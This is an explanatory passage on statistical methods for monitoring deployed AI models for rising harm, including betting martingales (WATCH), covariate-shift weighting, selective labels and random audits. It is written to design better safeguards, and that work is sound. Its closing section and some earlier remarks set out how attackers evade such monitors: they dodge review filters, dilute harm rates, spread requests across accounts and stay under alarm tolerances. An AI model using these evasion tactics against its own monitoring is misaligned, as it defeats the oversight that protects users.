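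An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the evaluator checks it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also adapts to covariate shift.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

As in conformal prediction, WATCH scores how unusual each new labelled example is. The p-value is the share of all the scores, including the example's own, that are higher than the example's, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

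As in the betting test by Almeida and colleagues, a gambler starts with one unit of money, this time betting on each p-value before seeing it. The gambler chooses ε = −1, 0 or 1, and the bet multiplies the money by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

Choosing ε = −1 wins money when p is below 0.5. If nothing has changed, the average p-value is 0.5, so the average factor is 1 for every choice of ε. The money is then a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value.

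By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. The average money can't exceed the one unit at the start, and the runs that reach c contribute at least c times their probability to that average. Setting the alarm at 20 units therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

In this example, the gambler always chooses −1, so each factor is 1.5 − p.

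| Observation | p-value | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 3.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 5.09 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 6.87 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 10.09 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 14.53 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 21.22 |

The money passes 20 at the tenth observation, and the monitor raises an alarm.

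Always choosing −1 over a long period without a shift would typically shrink the money by about 4% per observation, leaving about 0.01 units after 100 observations. The gambler would have to win back the loss before a real shift could cause an alarm. WATCH instead divides the money equally among five strategies that switch between bets at different rates. One of them always spreads its money evenly over the three values of ε. The three factors average exactly 1 for any p-value, so this fifth of the money never changes and the total never falls below 0.2 units.

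#### Betting directly on harm labels

These bets, like Hu and Lei's test, are inefficient for a yes-or-no harm label. Even if the risk of sensitive requests rises from 1% to 10%, a gambler who always chose −1 would tend to lose money.

A better bet multiplies the money by 10 after a harmful output and by 0.909 after a harmless one. The average factor is 1 if the risk is still 1%. If the risk has risen to 10%, the money reaches 20 after about 27 graded outputs on average, and within 44 outputs about 85% of the time. Those 44 outputs are similar to the 42 that the fixed-sample test in the previous section needed for 80% power, and the evaluator can check the results after every output.

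This bet relies on a good guess about the size of the increase. It tends to gain money only if the risk is above about 4%, so it would probably miss a rise from 1% to 2%. The gambler can guard against this by splitting the money among bets on increases of different sizes.

### Adapting to covariate shift

An unweighted martingale will eventually detect almost any change in the scores, including one caused by a harmless change in the mix of inputs. Suppose a grader scores each output for harm and always scores outputs on sensitive requests higher than outputs on ordinary ones. In the request example, sensitive requests make up 1% of the test, so their p-values are all below about 0.01. If sensitive requests rise to 5% of deployment, about 5% of the p-values fall below 0.01, and the martingale can grow.

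WATCH corrects for the change by weighting examples as in conformal prediction under covariate shift, so the p-value becomes the share of total weight on examples with higher scores. With a density ratio of 5, the p-values for sensitive requests spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. They make up 5% of all p-values, so the overall distribution is uniform again.

WATCH starts without the weights because they are unnecessary until the inputs change. It runs another martingale on the inputs alone, scoring each input by its distance from its nearest neighbours. When this martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to estimate the density ratio and updates it as more inputs arrive.

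### Detection delays and false alarms

Prinster and colleagues simulated conditional shifts by altering the outcomes in three real datasets, which cover medical spending, bike hire and superconductors. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks a model's error rate directly. The table shows the average number of labelled observations between the shift and the alarm. Two columns are for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The other two are for monitors with a weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm.

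| Data | WATCH, 1% | Error tracking, 1% | WATCH, 20,000 | Error tracking, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict guarantee, WATCH detected shifts three to five times as fast as error tracking, probably in part because it reacts to any change in the distribution of scores, while error tracking reacts only to evidence of more errors. Under the weaker guarantee, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. An unweighted martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the weights did not speed up detection.

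The weights reduce unnecessary alarms. In one experiment, the medical data shifted towards younger, better-educated patients, and the model's prediction intervals remained reliable. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. With slightly corrupted images, WATCH reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 for handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 for photographs, but it missed slightly more alarms in both cases.

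These results support using WATCH for ordinary prediction models. They provide little evidence about rare harms, since the experiments on tabular data used prediction intervals designed to miss 10% of the time. Prinster and colleagues leave language models and AI agents to future work.

### What an alarm means

WATCH tests the joint null hypothesis that the conditional distribution of outcomes is unchanged and the estimated density ratio is correct. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false, but it doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that the model has become more dangerous, because unusually large p-values can trigger an alarm too.

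In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues estimated the density ratio with logistic regression, which was too simple to separate the old inputs from the new ones. WATCH raised an alarm even though only the inputs had changed and the prediction intervals had become more likely to contain the outcome. A neural network estimated the ratio well enough to avoid the alarm.

WATCH also stops adding to its set of earlier examples once it begins adapting. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the false-alarm guarantee then requires the scores in this fixed set to match their true distribution exactly. Suppose the set contains 1,000 outputs on sensitive requests, where the true risk is 1%. There is about a 7% chance that five or fewer are harmful. If five are harmful and the monitor uses 0.5% as the normal risk, a gambler making the best bet could reach 100 units after roughly 2,400 new outputs,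 even though nothing has changed.

The null hypothesis also assumes that observations are independent. One user who sends the same kind of request 50 times in a row could therefore trigger an alarm.

#### Telling the causes apart

WATCH uses its input monitor to diagnose alarms from its main monitor. If the input monitor has not detected a change, WATCH attributes the alarm to conditional shift. If it has, WATCH attributes the alarm to a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

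This works if only one kind of shift occurs. If sensitive requests become both more common and more dangerous, as in the request example, both monitors would eventually raise an alarm. WATCH would then attribute the alarms to covariate shift, although conditional shift causes most of the extra harm. In a product whose traffic keeps changing, the input monitor will probably detect a change eventually, after which WATCH can no longer diagnose conditional shift. WATCH can also mistake covariate shift for conditional shift if the input monitor misses a change that the main monitor detects.

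An evaluator can investigate a suspected shift by comparing harm rates within each type of request or by sending identical prompts to the old and new systems.

### Monitoring inputs or harm

Some monitors use only inputs, so nobody has to grade anything. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that measures how each input activates a layer of a neural network and calculates the distance from the average activations for each class of training input. Statistical tests then compare these distances between training and deployment. In image experiments, this method detected covariate shift better than tests on the network's final outputs, often by a wide margin.

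An input monitor that records only topics would miss attackers' use of fictional stories, because the story is a hidden feature. A monitor that uses the network's activations might detect the stories, but it can't show whether they lead to harm. It would also miss a change in the software or tools if the inputs stayed the same.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only if the risk has increased by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper confidence bound U on the risk in the test and a lower bound L_t on the risk in deployment after t graded outputs. The lower bound is valid at all times at once, and the monitor raises an alarm when

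L_t > U + tolerance.

This method doesn't require a density ratio. Unlike WATCH, which uses a fixed set of examples, it allows for uncertainty in the test risk. Its guarantee holds even if the deployment distribution keeps changing, as long as observations are independent. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting for a similar purpose.

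The bounds have to be tight when harms are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores the variance, requires about 1.8 million test results to bring U within 0.1 percentage points of the measured rate at 97.5% confidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance, which are much tighter when most outputs are harmless.

When the distribution keeps changing, L_t bounds the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. An average can hide a recent increase. Suppose the harm rate is 0.06% for a year and then rises to 0.51%. After a week of constant traffic at the higher rate, the running risk is only 0.068%. If the tolerance allows the risk to double, the running risk takes 56 days to exceed the limit, even if someone grades every output.

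Starting a new test at every time point solves this problem, because some of the tests will contain only recent data. One version of WATCH adds up the winnings of gamblers who started at each earlier time and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. However, this guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations. With c = 20,000 and 1,000 graded outputs a day, there could be a false alarm every 20 days on average.

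### When reviewers grade only flagged outputs

All monitors of harm need labels, but the labels usually come from a biased sample of outputs. Suppose 510 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and reviewers grade only the 1,000 outputs that a filter flags. If they find 50 harmful outputs, the harm rate among reviewed outputs is 5%, about ten times the true rate. Dividing the 50 by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.05%, about a tenth of the true rate. If attackers learn to avoid the filter, both figures could fall while the true rate rises.

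Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine it with covariate shift. To apply their method to harmful outputs, let P be last month's traffic, which reviewers graded selectively, and Q this month's, which nobody has graded. Besides covariate shift and a bounded density ratio, they make two assumptions about the reviews:

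- **Selection on observables.** Among inputs with the same description x, whether someone graded the output is unrelated to whether it was harmful.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of input had at least some minimum probability of review.

Let D equal 1 if someone graded the output and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability of review for an input with description x. Then

R_Q = E_P[w(x) × (D/π(x)) × y].

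Dividing by π(x) weights each graded output to account for similar outputs that nobody graded, and w(x) adjusts for the new mix of inputs. In the request example, suppose reviewers grade half of the outputs on sensitive requests and 1% of the rest. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 outputs under P.

| Type of request | Graded | Harmful outputs found | 1/π | w | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
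| Ordinary | 990 | 0.099 | 100 | 0.96 | 9.5 |
| Sensitive | 500 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |

The total is 59.5 per 100,000, which is the correct deployment risk under covariate shift. The raw harm rate among graded outputs is 0.34%, nearly six times as high.

Ulichney and Coston also estimate the conditional risk and use it to correct the weighted average, as in the double estimator for covariate shift described earlier. They tested their estimator on records from American intensive care units, where a patient's outcome is known only if a doctor ordered the relevant laboratory test. With simulated outcomes, it had the smallest bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. With real outcomes, its estimates differed from those of methods that corrected only one of the two problems, but the true error rates were unknown.

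The available data can't confirm selection on observables or covariate shift. Suppose the filter never flags requests that include a fictional story, so reviewers see only sensitive requests without one. These never lead to harm, and the weighted estimate falls from 0.06% to about 0.01%. Recording in the description x whether a request includes a story would at least reveal the problem, because requests with a story would have no chance of review, which violates positivity. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every estimator they tried became more biased as selection depended more on an unrecorded variable, or as the conditional distribution changed more.

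A safeguard can also change the outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses a hospital warning system that makes high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. If the treatment works, their outcomes no longer show how accurate the warning was. Similarly, a filter that blocks dangerous outputs makes the model look safer than it would be without the filter.

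### Random audits

An evaluator can avoid the assumption about selection by randomly choosing which outputs to grade. The evaluator then knows the probability of review, and no hidden feature can affect it. Auditing current traffic this way also avoids the covariate shift assumption, because it measures R_Q directly.

Random audits are inefficient when harm is rare. With an alarm at 20 units, detecting a rise in the overall harm rate from 0.06% to 0.51% takes at least 470 graded outputs on average, even with the best bet. Auditing only sensitive requests reduces this to about 27 but would miss new harms from ordinary requests.

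It is usually better to grade all flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest, because grading only the flagged ones misses the harmful outputs that the filter didn't flag. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 50 harmful outputs and missed 460 among the 99,000 it didn't flag. A random audit of 1,000 of those 99,000 would find about 4.6 harmful outputs on average, and each would count as 99. Adding the 50 flagged ones gives an estimate that averages the true total of 510, with a standard error of about 210.

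Automatic graders can label the outputs that people don't review. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small random sample of true labels to correct the machine's mistakes. Their estimate is

η × (average machine label on unreviewed outputs) + average of (true label − η × machine label) on reviewed outputs,

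where η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine. The two machine terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the automatic grader is, provided that η depends only on earlier data. Monitors that use no true labels instead need assumptions about the model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues consider hard to validate. They report faster and more accurate monitoring than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

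The gain from using machine labels may be small for rare harms. With the grader from the first section's example, setting η to 1 makes the variance about ten times larger than it would be without the machine labels. The best value of η is about 0.09, which reduces the variance by only 9%.

### Attacks that end before the alarm

An adversary may finish an attack before a monitor that accumulates evidence can detect it. Each bet in WATCH multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.5, so going from 1 unit to 100 takes at least 12 labelled observations. If evaluators grade a random 1% of outputs, collecting 12 labels takes about 1,200 outputs. An attacker who obtains 50 harmful outputs and then stops has a 60% chance that none of them are graded.

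Even a successful alarm comes after some harm. Suppose the evaluator audits 1% of sensitive requests and uses the bet that needs about 27 graded outputs. Users will have sent about 2,700 sensitive requests before the alarm, and about 270 will have led to harmful outputs. If the developer then blocks the wording and attackers find another that works equally well, a similar number of harmful outputs could follow before the next alarm. Auditing 10% of sensitive requests instead would reduce the number of harmful outputs to about 27 per attack.

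Milder attacks take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that its method's expected delay depends inversely on the increase in risk. An attacker can exploit this by also sending harmless requests. Adding four harmless sensitive requests for every existing one would lower the harm rate from 10% to 2% without changing the number of harmful outputs. The bet on a tenfold increase would then tend to lose money. Tracking harmful outputs per account as well as per request would make this tactic less effective, unless the attacker spreads the requests over many accounts.

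A patient attacker can also exploit the monitor's tolerance by keeping the harm rate within it. If the normal harm rate is 0.06% and the monitor allows it to double, attackers can cause up to 6,000 extra harmful outputs for every 10 million requests without violating the null hypothesis. A lower tolerance would reduce that number, but the monitor would raise more alarms about ordinary changes in use. For harms so serious that a single case is unacceptable, the developer has to block the output before it reaches the user, because even a perfect monitor would detect the problem too late.
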